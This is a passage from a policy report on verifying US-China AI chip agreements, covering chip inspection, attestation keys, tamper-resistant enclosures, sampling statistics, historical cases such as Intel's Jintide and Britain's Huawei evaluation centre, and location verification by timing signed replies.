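Checking that the factory built the agreed design is more mechanical. A laboratory strips the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the layout file. This destroys the chip. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) describes a public test of the method. One team altered the design files of four finished chips, and another looked for places where the files and chips differed. According to All About Circuits, the second team found 37 of the 40 changes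 and did better on the three chips with older, larger features (90, 65 and 40 nanometres) than on the fourth, a 28-nanometre chip.

Better microscopes would not fully close that gap. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to study standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip. In every cell library, they found cells with different functions that look the same or nearly the same from the back of the chip. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs that they could not tell apart using their measure. They then laid out a version of Ibex, the open-source processor core used in the OpenTitan security chip, and swapped two of its cells. In simulation, the altered core gave every program full privileges. They did not manufacture the altered core, but an inspector working from images like those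 in the dataset would have passed it.

This result has limits that matter for a treaty. More expensive imaging methods can distinguish some of the lookalike cells, and electrical tests might detect some swaps. Analysts can also list the confusable cells in advance, so a standard for the security module could ban them with little loss of speed or increase in area. There is good reason to build the module on an older manufacturing process with a well-studied library, because the smallest features tested were the hardest to check and leading accelerators use much smaller ones.

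Both studies assume that the original design contains no deliberate flaws. If it does, a perfect match between the chip and the design file shows only that the factory reproduced them.

### Keys and firmware

In the simplest form of attestation, each chip holds its own private key, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. Someone who receives a report uses the public key to check that the chip signed it, and also checks that the maker signed the certificate.

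Anyone who holds the maker's certificate-signing key can pass both checks without a chip. They can generate a new key pair on an ordinary computer, certify the public key as belonging to some chip, and sign any statement with the private key. China could not detect the forgery by examining the report, because it would pass every test that a real one passes. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to forge reports, but if the American government could secretly compel it to, China would probably never learn of the order. The forger could also invent reports from chips in China and use them to accuse China of a violation, so a maker-held key endangers even a country that complies.

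A copied device key has the same effect on a smaller scale. Even if inspectors confirm that the circuit has no path by which the key could leave, they cannot tell whether someone kept a copy when the factory installed the key, because copying leaves no mark on the chip.

There are partial remedies. Nvidia already supplies lookup tables of device keys so that isolated data centres can check attestations offline. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that every party monitoring production publish its own table and that outsiders compare them. The maker could not then invent a chip later, because its key would be missing from China's table. To guard against keys being copied during production, a chip could derive its key from tiny random variations in its own hardware, using a physically unclonable function. Nobody would insert a key, but China would have to trust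 the circuit that generates it, which inspectors can at least examine. The signature scheme must also last, because, as Ansari notes, the owner has to replace the hardware when the cryptography built into it becomes obsolete.

Firmware remains a problem after inspection because it keeps changing. Secure boot normally lets the maker decide what a chip may run, so an agreement would have to revoke the maker's signing key. It could then require both governments to sign each update. Before signing, each government could compile the published source code itself and check that the result is identical to the update file.

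Two weak points would remain. Firmware reports on itself, so a malicious first stage could give a false report, and inspectors would have to read the memory that stores this stage directly from sample chips. A two-signature rule would also let either government block an urgent repair. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that chips could be designed to stop working unless they install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Either government would then have a kill switch, because it could halt the chips by refusing to sign. A longer interval would reduce this danger but leave known flaws unrepaired for longer.

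### Opening the device

Researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security hardware of leading companies, and Nvidia does not claim that its attestation withstands a sophisticated physical attack. A data-centre owner working with its own government would have years to attack the chips undisturbed.

In a FlexHEG, the added processor, called the "guarantee processor", shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator, and the device wipes its signing key if sensors detect a break-in. Enclosures like this exist for much smaller chips. In mid-2025 only four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the top rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM product. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* nevertheless concludes that states can probably defeat the best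 current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. An enclosure for AI chips must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which makes it harder to seal.

Ansari argues that verification should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. This is convincing for large-scale cheating. A state might open one enclosure without leaving a trace, but doing it to thousands, under cameras and with surprise inspections, would be much riskier.

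Inspections need not reveal much. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect a person walking through a data centre to see little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, all of which an inspector is there to see. The number of chips makes inspection difficult. The paper proposes a full check at the start, then repeat checks after maintenance or on request, and random visits. An inspector can confirm that a seal looks intact and that a registered chip is still in place, but cannot rule out a skilled intrusion that left no mark.

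### What random sampling can catch

Cutting a chip open makes it unusable, so inspectors have to work from samples. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a small random share of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and imaging some of those in detail.

Let p be the share examined and n the number of compromised devices. Each compromised device escapes selection with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

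1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Compromised devices | Examining 1 in 1,000 | Examining 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The chance of finding at least one compromised chip reaches 95% when the number of chips examined (n) times the share that are compromised (p) is about three. For a given n and p, the number of honest chips does not affect this chance. But inspectors who examine a fixed share of the chips lose more of them when the fleet is larger. At one in a thousand, they would lose up to 1,000 chips from a fleet of a million. If only 100 chips in that fleet were compromised, inspectors would have to examine about 30,000, or 3% of the fleet, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

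A secret training run would need thousands of compromised chips, so checking a modest sample would probably expose it. But sampling offers almost no protection against model theft. Aarne and Petrie point out that extracting a powerful model from a protected system may take only one compromised device, which a one-in-a-thousand sample would miss 99.9% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory recognises a compromised chip. If it does so with probability d, the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand and d at 10%, the inspectors would have only a 9.5% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad devices, and a 26% chance if there were 3,000. If d is zero, they catch nothing even if they examine every chip. The rival will choose a flaw that makes d as low as possible. A score such as 37 out of 40 measures success against the changes that one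 team happened to make, so it is weak evidence of d for a flaw chosen to defeat the microscope. If the flaw is in the original design, every chip has it, so the number sampled barely matters and detection depends on whether the inspectors can recognise the flaw.

The inspectors must also choose the samples themselves, after the factory has finished the chips. Aarne and Petrie add that devices should be assigned to buyers at random, so that nobody can send a bad batch to a chosen customer. Mixing American and Chinese orders would be a strong safeguard, because an American saboteur would risk sending doctored chips to Chinese laboratories. Export controls prevent this mixing for the best accelerators, which China cannot buy.

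### Three ways to arrive at a trusted design

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to get a design that rival states could accept: closely examining an existing design, creating a new one together, or combining redundant parts from each side.

Examining an existing design is the cheapest and fastest option, since companies already build security modules for commercial reasons. But commercial modules tend to be integrated with the rest of a proprietary chip, so other makers could not easily copy the module alone. Their designers also worked to tight deadlines and did not have hostile states in mind.

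Open-source modules avoid much of this. OpenTitan is an open design for a root-of-trust chip, and Caliptra is an open root of trust that manufacturers can build into a larger processor. Anyone can study these designs, and most of their content falls outside American export controls because it is published. But reviewers could still miss a subtle flaw, and American companies played a leading part in both projects. Aarne and Petrie think an international review could deal with most suspicions by demanding a justification for every design choice, but they concede that a sufficiently suspicious state might accept only a new design.

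In a joint design, the suspicious state would take part from the start. Slipping in an odd design choice is harder when the people it would harm are taking part and can ask for an alternative. The two sides could also write requirements to suit a treaty instead of reusing those written for the cloud business.

Joint design takes time and requires American and Chinese engineers to share a great deal of unpublished work, which is the kind of exchange that both countries' laws obstruct most. If one side understands a technique much better than the other, it can also steer the choice towards something only its own experts know how to break, without the other side noticing. Aarne and Petrie think the case for joint work is strongest for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less mature science than chip logic and much harder to verify by proof.

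With redundant parts, each bloc designs and makes a security processor to the same public specification, so the two sides don't need to agree on a single trusted one. Every message passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in the American processor would be useless unless the Chinese one had a matching flaw. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, provided they believed the blocs were not colluding. If both processors signed each report, the American maker could not forge a report alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the parts might raise the security overhead from 5% of the cost to 10%, which they consider tolerable.

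This arrangement fails in different ways:

- Either bloc could build a processor that disagrees on command and so shuts the device down. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests three processors and a vote, but then somebody has to make the third, and both governments have to trust that maker.
- A mistake in the shared specification would appear in both processors, and their outputs would match.
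- Both processors depend on what reaches them. If the accelerator sends them false measurements, they will agree on a false report. Placing them on the only path for data in and out of the accelerator makes this harder.
- Something has to compare the outputs, and whoever can reach that part can defeat the whole arrangement.

To solve the last problem, the comparing part has to sit inside an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each side could make the enclosures for the other side's chips, so that whoever builds an enclosure also wants it to be secure. They would not have the two sides make guarantee processors for each other, because a deliberate flaw there could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

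A mixture of approaches looks most realistic for the United States and China. Both could review an open-source design for the logic, each could make its own processor from it, and their joint work could focus mainly on the enclosure. They would then need to exchange few files privately. The enclosure also reveals less about accelerator design than any other part of the system, and nobody yet knows how to build one well enough.

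### Samples, files and updates under the controls

A Chinese laboratory can learn a lot from H20s and H200s that China has bought lawfully, but it can learn less from them about American compliance, because American companies would probably run the most important training on newer accelerators that the controls keep from China. Purchased chips are also a poor sample, because the seller decides which ones to ship and lawful H200s must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States before reaching China. A suspicious inspector would assume that any doctored chips had been held back.

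The layout files are a bigger obstacle. Without them, the laboratory can photograph a chip but has nothing to compare the photographs with. It would have to reconstruct the circuit from the images. Engineers do this for patent disputes and failure analysis, but it would be a huge job for a whole accelerator. Publishing the module's layout would let the laboratory check the module, but the connections between the module and the accelerator would stay secret, and an inspector needs those to rule out a decoy.

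Firmware updates make this a recurring problem. Each update could need a new American licence if reviewers in Beijing need its unpublished source code. A three-month update cycle would leave very little time for the application, the review and the second government's signature. Publishing the module's firmware would remove most of the delay. Nvidia would probably resist publishing the rest. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that disclosure may do less harm than it appears to, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs.

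BIS could license all of this under an agreement. Until then, the controls make it hard for Chinese laboratories to practise on the right chips and test their methods, so Beijing would have to decide without that experience whether to accept the American reports.

### Inspection in a third country

The two governments could avoid sending the newest chips to China by examining them together in a third country, such as Switzerland. Chinese inspectors would choose chips at random in American data centres, both sides would seal them for the journey, and staff from both countries would take them apart in a laboratory that neither government controlled. Each side could bring its own microscopes, and no chip would end up in China's possession. Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for computing, in which a data centre verified by both sides can analyse secret data without revealing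 it.

Holding the inspection in a third country does not remove the legal problem, because a version of the deemed-export rule applies there too. Letting a Chinese inspector study detailed images of a new Nvidia chip in Zurich would very plausibly count as a controlled export. The United States would still have to authorise the inspection, though it would find that easier than authorising a shipment of chips to China.

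The laboratory could limit what the inspectors see. Nvidia would deposit an encrypted layout file, a computer would compare it with the images, and the inspectors would learn only whether the two matched. They would have to trust the computer, but this is easier than trusting the chip, because the comparison can run on several simple machines from different suppliers, with each side providing some of them. A match would show that the factory had built the layout in the file, but that layout could itself contain hidden functions, so the Chinese side would still need to read the security module's design in full.

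Supervised inspection would be weakest at finding cleverly hidden flaws. A good laboratory would want months to study a chip unsupervised, and China would not want to show its best methods to American observers. Some of those methods presumably belong to its intelligence services, which would also like to use them against American chips outside the agreement. China would have good reason to ask for samples to take home. The United States could perhaps agree if the small security module were made separately from the accelerator and China took only the module.

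Separate modules would also let the two sides move production. Aarne and Petrie want a representative of each major bloc in every facility that makes guarantee processors, and independent testing afterwards. Chinese officials seem unlikely to be stationed in the Taiwanese factories that make most leading accelerators. But a simple module made with an older manufacturing process could come from a factory in a neutral country, where observers from both sides could record each device's public key as it left the production line.

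A state could therefore check that a factory followed an agreed layout by inspecting chips in a third country, without the chips being exported to it. Joint production there would also help with keys. Inspection there would be a poor substitute for studying the design in private.

### American trust in a Chinese chip

The US government would find it easier to trust an Nvidia chip in China than a Huawei one. Nvidia answers to American law, so American officials would worry mainly about what the Chinese owner had done to the chip since buying it. The designer and owner of a Huawei Ascend chip would both be Chinese and subject to orders from the Chinese government. Huawei could forge reports for that government, just as Nvidia could for the American one.

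Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, the same family of features that Nvidia uses for attestation, so the hardware offers a starting point. BIS has also promised not to pursue American laboratories that cut up an Ascend for technical analysis. In this narrow respect, American inspectors have more freedom with China's best chip than Chinese inspectors have with America's. American inspectors would still face the same sampling problem, because chips bought on the open market may differ from those in a Chinese state laboratory.

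American inspectors would also have to check how powerful the chip is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an untrusted designer might publish false specifications. If Huawei understated an Ascend's speed, a data centre could do more work than its declared chips seemed to allow. Inspectors could estimate the chip's performance by running it beside a chip of known performance, or calculate it precisely by scanning its circuits and measuring its clock speed.

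They would need Huawei's cooperation for everything else. They would ask for the layout of the security module and its connections, the firmware source code, a say over updates, and permission to have observers present when the keys are made. Chinese rules on cryptographic technology and undisclosed vulnerabilities would hinder this, and American rules would stop the inspectors from helping Huawei fix any flaws they found. Beijing would almost certainly demand the same access to Nvidia's newest chips in return, which American export controls currently stop Nvidia from giving.

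## Earlier cases of rivals sharing or inspecting hardware

Companies have granted some of this access before, usually to keep selling in a country that distrusted them. Intel let Chinese engineers put monitoring chips around its processor cores, AMD licensed a processor design to Chinese partners, and Huawei opened its source code to a laboratory whose staff the British government had vetted. The makers of a standard security chip changed its specification so that China could use its own cryptography. American export controls helped end AMD's arrangement and badly disrupted Huawei's.

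### Chinese monitors around Intel's cores

In 2016 Intel partnered with Tsinghua University and Montage Technology, a Shanghai chip designer, to meet the security needs of its server customers in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip designer repacks Intel 5th Gen Xeon Emerald Rapids CPUs*. The resulting product, Jintide, combines Intel Xeon cores with Chinese chips that monitor the cores' activity. ServeTheHome's *Jintide Security Auditing Platform for Intel Xeon CPUs* describes it as an auditing mechanism for Intel processors.

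*Jintide* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) starts from the view that nobody can prove a chip trustworthy, since a few extra logic gates or a change in the silicon's chemical doping may be enough to subvert it. The design therefore checks what the processor does while it runs. One Chinese chip in the package sits between the Xeon and its peripherals and records the traffic. Modified buffer chips on the memory modules record reads and writes. Another chip in the package analyses the recordings. TSMC made the traffic-recording chip and the analysis chip in Taiwan on a 28-nanometre process.

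A check covers about 100 microseconds of work:

1. The monitor saves the contents of the processor's documented registers.
2. It records all memory and peripheral traffic during the interval, then saves the registers again.
3. The analysis chip replays the same instructions from the same starting point, using a model of how Intel's manual says the processor behaves.
4. It compares the results, ignoring differences the designers consider harmless, such as an extra memory read, and reporting suspicious ones, such as a wrong value written to memory.

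Liu and colleagues give the example of a Trojan in the Xeon's microcode, the low-level program that carries out the chip's instructions. The Trojan copies an encryption key into an undocumented register and later gives it to an attacker's program. The replay has no such register, so the attacker's program gets a different value there and the monitor detects the mismatch.

The monitor has to be recording when this happens, and recording slows the processor down. Liu and colleagues give these figures, some of them measured and the rest calculated:

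| Time between checks | Speed lost | Chance of detection on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.98% | 0.002% |
| 5 seconds | 4.02% | 0.004% |
| 1 second | 8.16% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 seconds | 15.42% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 seconds | 22.71% | 0.2% |

A single Jintide processor is therefore almost useless as a detector, so the designers rely on large numbers of them. If 300,000 processors each run a check every ten seconds, the chance that at least one detects the attack is 99.8%. With 1,000 processors, it is only 2%. This assumes that the attack occurs on every machine and that someone collects the alarms. An attack on a few chosen machines would very probably go undetected.

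Montage may not have sold enough processors for this to work. Montage Technology's *Annual Report 2025* shows that all but about 700 million yuan of the company's revenue from 2023 to 2025 came from its other product line, interconnect chips, which leaves roughly $100 million for Jintide. Tom's Hardware's *China gets Intel Xeon 6P Granite Rapids CPUs repackaged with added security* gives an American retail price of about $10,400 for the Intel equivalent of one recent model. Even at an average of $1,000 each, Montage would have sold only about 100,000 processors in three years. Some of those may not have the runtime check, because the company also sells a version that relies on checks made beforehand.

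The method has limits that higher sales would not remove. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no general rule detects every attack, and that rules cannot detect some attacks at all. Monitoring a processor also does not reveal who else holds its keys. Jintide partly addresses that problem by including its own root of trust in the package, which can hold the Xeon in reset during start-up.

The partnership has lasted into a sixth generation, which Montage has launched with up to 86 Intel cores. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese government, healthcare and financial organisations to use it. Intel has supplied processors for several generations of a product whose selling point is that the customer need not trust Intel. This is the best evidence that an American chipmaker will tolerate a rival country's monitor beside its processors. However, Intel did not have to give up its design files, because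 the monitor compares the chip with its published manual.

### AMD's licence to Hygon

In 2016, AMD agreed to license processor technology to a joint venture called THATIC for $293 million plus royalties, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV*. Its Chinese partners included the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two companies, HMC and Hygon, carried out the work. AMD owned 51% of HMC and 30% of Hygon, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*.

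TechPowerUp's *AMD Halts Further x86 Technology Licensing to China* (2019) describes Hygon's Dhyana processors as apparent copies of AMD's Epyc server chips with cryptography approved by the Chinese government. A Chinese company took an American high-performance design and added security functions that its own government accepted. A jointly built accelerator containing a treaty module would need much the same arrangement.

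It's unclear how much the Chinese side learned about the cores. Wccftech's *AMD THATIC Hit With U.S. Blacklist, No More Zen Cores For China* reports that AMD says it never transferred the register-transfer-level code, the detailed description from which engineers produce a chip's circuits. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2019 that AMD had improperly passed critical technology to its partners. AMD denied this the next day (Pressman, 2019, *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China*).

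Either version poses a problem for a verification project. If AMD withheld the code, Hygon could add its own cryptography but could not search the cores for a hidden flaw. If AMD handed it over, the partners gained the knowledge that worried the US government. An inspector needs to read the same files that export controls are meant to protect, and nobody seems to have found a way to structure a deal like Hygon's that avoids this conflict.

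In early June 2019, before the government acted, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company was not licensing any more of this technology to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS put Hygon and two related design companies on the Entity List on 24 June, along with the supercomputer maker Sugon and a computing institute in Wuxi. BIS adopted a presumption of denial and allowed no licence exceptions (Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Adds Five Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2019)). According to Wccftech, officials feared that the technology could help China simulate nuclear explosions, among other military uses.

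After the listing, AMD would also have needed a licence to send Hygon an unpublished correction to the licensed cores. The listing ended the cooperation, but Hygon survived and now supplies some of China's domestically made AI computing.

Intel's partnership probably lasted partly because Intel shipped finished cores while AMD licensed a design, but the two companies also had different partners. Sugon's links to Hygon gave Washington a military reason to act, and BIS might have listed the same companies even if they had only been buying chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel-Tsinghua Jintide Xeon Processor* (2019), published two months after the listing, remarked on the curious timing of the Jintide presentation. Intel could not have been confident that summer that its partnership would still exist in 2026.

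### Britain's examination of Huawei

The British case comes closest to the inspection regime a treaty would need, and its annual reports are unusually frank. Huawei and the British government set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment bound for British telecoms networks. Huawei owned it, but the staff needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products they examined. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and Ernst & Young audited the evaluation centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year.

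The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) judged that, for 2015–16, any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance". The board did not return to its earlier view in later reports.

One reason was that the centre could read Huawei's source code but could not show that the software running in British networks was built from it. Huawei's build process was so complicated and poorly controlled that compiling the source and comparing the result with the shipped version became a research project. The HCSEC Oversight Board's report on 2018 described one early success, with a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could deploy the matched version because it depended on other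 components that their networks lacked.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the board still called this a bespoke project and doubted that Huawei could sustain it. The board had also pointed out that a match shows only that the inspectors have been reading the right code, not that the code is secure.

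Huawei also supplied too many versions. Four British operators were using five versions of its 5G base station in 2019, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from a global product line, but the board saw no evidence of that, so the centre could not rely on anyone else's analysis. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, and they completed 42 product evaluations and four studies of whole network deployments.

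The code was poor. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, many of them basic errors such as default passwords and unprotected memory. When Huawei repaired one set of critical flaws in 2019, it introduced another major problem. The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state, but a state that wanted to plant a flaw in such code could have hidden it among the hundreds of accidental ones.

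The NCSC argued that finding all this showed the model was working, which is largely right. The centre could give even limited assurance only because it understood the defects in the installed equipment so well. But its inspectors had source code, nearly a decade of practice and the maker's cooperation, and they still did not reach a clear answer. American inspectors looking at an Ascend, or Chinese inspectors looking at an H200, would start with much less.

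The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was of national importance, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while Britain protected itself, as it did in 2019. An agreement between the United States and China would need a rule for when to tell the maker about a flaw, because a government that finds one while inspecting a rival's chips could also use it to attack them.

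### The American listing reaches a British laboratory

The 2019 Entity List decision against Huawei also covered Huawei UK, which included the centre. This meant that the British staff who worked there to protect British networks were working for a listed organisation. The listing delayed or blocked some of their purchases of testing tools and equipment, but they kept to their schedule that year.

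According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the centre could keep running only by moving to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. It moved on 1 November 2020, nearly a year and a half after the original listing. Huawei remained the ultimate owner, and the controls on the centre's independence stayed the same.

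Huawei's response to the controls caused a more lasting problem. It began replacing American components with parts from other designers, and the centre started analysing the modified products in late 2019. The centre expected to need more people and more skill in hardware analysis to reach the same level of confidence, which might limit how many products it could examine. Its knowledge of the older equipment was less useful for the new generation. The listing probably also made it harder for Huawei to get support for another company's outdated operating system, which still ran on a very large number of circuit boards in British networks.

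In May 2020 the United States extended its export controls to more foreign-made products for Huawei. The NCSC was concerned that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some Huawei products, and in July it advised operators to stop buying them. That month the British government also decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. It has since closed the oversight committee and says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

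The board had lowered its verdict before the listing, so export controls were not the main reason for the limited assurance. But they made a struggling inspection harder by slowing the inspectors' access to tools and giving the inspected company a reason to redesign its hardware. Both could easily happen again with AI chips. Huawei has to keep changing its Ascend designs as controls on memory and manufacturing change, and American inspectors would have to redo part of their analysis each time.

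### One standard, two sets of cryptography

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a small chip that holds a computer's keys and reports which software the computer loaded at startup. It does for an ordinary computer much of what attestation would do for an accelerator. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the specification.

China objected to foreign chips of this kind on security grounds. Ye, writing in the South China Morning Post in 2021, traces the ban to 1999. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, China set up a group in 2006 to develop a trusted-computing system with its own intellectual property, and in December 2007 it published a specification for a domestic equivalent of the TPM, the trusted cryptography module (TCM). As late as 2015, encryption products, including TPM chips, could be sold or used in China only if the Chinese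 authorities had certified them, according to the International Cryptographic Module Conference's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015).

The next version of the international standard, TPM 2.0, made a compromise easier. It lets manufacturers add new cryptographic algorithms as needed instead of fixing one set for everybody, according to Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0*. China, Russia and the United States all voted in 2015 to make it an international standard, according to the group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard*. The group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) lists the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 as supported. SM2 signs messages, SM3 produces the short fingerprints used to check that data has not changed, and SM4 encrypts.

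Manufacturers could then build a chip that met the international standard and suited Chinese rules. The blogger kurtsh (2019) reports that the Chinese company Nationz makes TPM 2.0-compatible chips, which Microsoft puts in the Surface computers it sells in China. Server makers can leave the choice to the buyer. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* says that the server's built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China, but customers there can plug in a card with either a TCM or a TPM.

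Some disagreement remained. A later draft of a Chinese standard for printers, copiers and similar office machines would have made the TCM compulsory. Foreign suppliers complained in 2023 about the cost of replacing their TPMs, and the final version, released in September 2024, made the TCM optional.

The TPM 2.0 case is encouraging for the most routine part of a verification agreement, because it shows that American and Chinese organisations can share a message format and a set of commands while each keeps its own algorithms and suppliers. Such work also fits the kind of standards activity that BIS permits. The case is much weaker evidence that either government would believe the other's reports. China voted for a common specification but kept the right to put a Chinese chip in machines on its own territory, and its vote did not commit it to trust a TPM in the United States.

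### What carries over to AI chips

In all of these computing cases, a buyer or the buyer's government wanted protection from a foreign maker, so the cases are informative about hostile designers. They provide very little evidence about hostile owners, because the buyer held the equipment and had every reason to keep the monitor accurate. Treaty verification also has to convince a foreign government about machines it does not hold. If a Jintide-style monitor sat beside Nvidia chips in an American data centre and reported to Beijing, the people with physical access to it would be the same people it was meant to check.

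Nuclear arms control has used random choice between identical sets of equipment to deal with equipment on a rival's territory. If China supplied small monitors for American data centres, the United States would worry that they steal secrets. China could deliver the monitors in matched pairs, and American officials could toss a coin to decide which monitor in each pair to install and which to take apart.

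If China had doctored one monitor in a pair, the Americans would have a one-in-two chance of dismantling it. If it had doctored both, they would certainly dismantle a doctored one. China might get one doctored monitor through, but its chance of doing so in each of ten pairs would be at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. These odds hold only if the laboratory can recognise the change. China, in turn, would worry that the Americans had altered the installed monitors, so it would want seals on them and the right to take back a random few for examination.

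The method suits an instrument that is cheap enough to discard, simple enough to understand once taken apart, and free of secrets its supplier wants to protect. Nuclear verification can use such instruments. They are few and fairly simple, and keeping a spare seismometer does not help a country build a better bomb.

A modern accelerator meets none of these conditions, because it is the object under inspection, the instrument that produces the report, and the technology that export controls are meant to keep from China. If the United States offered matched pairs of its newest accelerators, it would have to deliver chips it refuses to sell to China before each Chinese inspection could begin.

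Random choice becomes useful again if the monitor is a separate device. Jintide and the Lenovo card both show that a security component can come from a different country than the processor it serves. The export controls would also be less of an obstacle, though they would still matter. Sending a Chinese monitor from the United States back to China for examination would be an export. A simple device might well need no licence, unless it was going to Huawei, but recordings of an H200's internal traffic could count as controlled technology. Attaching an American monitor to an Ascend server would raise the question of whether the monitor's supplier was servicing a prohibited chip.

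The engineering carries over less well to AI accelerators. Jintide records memory traffic by replacing buffer chips on removable memory modules. An H200's memory sits inside the same package as the processor, so outsiders cannot add a recorder there after manufacture. That memory also moves about 4.8 terabytes a second, or 480 megabytes in 100 microseconds. Jintide's tracing chip sets aside about 31 megabytes to record memory traffic for the same length of time. Outsiders would probably have to monitor the slower links between chips and infer the rest, or else rely on a monitor that the chipmaker designs into the package, which brings back the problem of trusting the chipmaker.

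The British experience with source code should apply almost unchanged to attestation, which depends on firmware. An agreement could require matching builds and a single version for everybody from the start. Huawei found both very hard to add to existing products, but they would be far easier to include in a new module with little code.

A verification body can't assume that its purpose protects it from export controls, since a British government-backed laboratory with no military customers had to change companies to escape them. Before starting, the inspectors would need written authorisation from BIS covering their tools, their partners and the unpublished fixes they might have to exchange. That authorisation would have to remain valid if BIS later listed one of the Chinese participants. A single decision turned AMD's partners from licensees into prohibited recipients, and a module that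 governments rely on for years would still need to receive repairs after a decision like that.

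## How location verification for export enforcement works

The kind of on-chip verification closest to widespread use checks only where a chip is. American officials want to use it to catch smugglers, who have probably moved chips equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s into China. Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, while others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

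BIS knows where an exporter said a chip would go but has few ways to find out where it went. Avellar (2026) reports in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the agency struggles to carry out even its existing checks, largely because of its small budget and outdated technology. Location verification would help BIS decide which warehouses and data centres to visit first.

### Timing a signed reply

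The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that chip designers could add it through software alone. It works like this:

1. An operator sets up a "landmark" server at a known place, such as Singapore.
2. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
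3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.

The random number stops an owner from replaying an old answer. A relay in Singapore would not help a smuggler either, because only the chip can sign. The relay would have to forward the number to the chip, wherever the chip was, and wait for the reply.

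The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling there and back.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a Singapore server in 5 ms, it is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 ms to answer, even over a straight cable and with no time spent on the signature.

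A stricter test uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no signal can travel faster and signals in microwave links and hollow-core fibre come close. Under this test, a 5 ms reply puts the chip within 750 km, and the fastest possible reply from Shenzhen takes just over 17 ms.

| Reply to the Singapore server | Farthest the chip can be (fibre) | Farthest the chip can be (vacuum) | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
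|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

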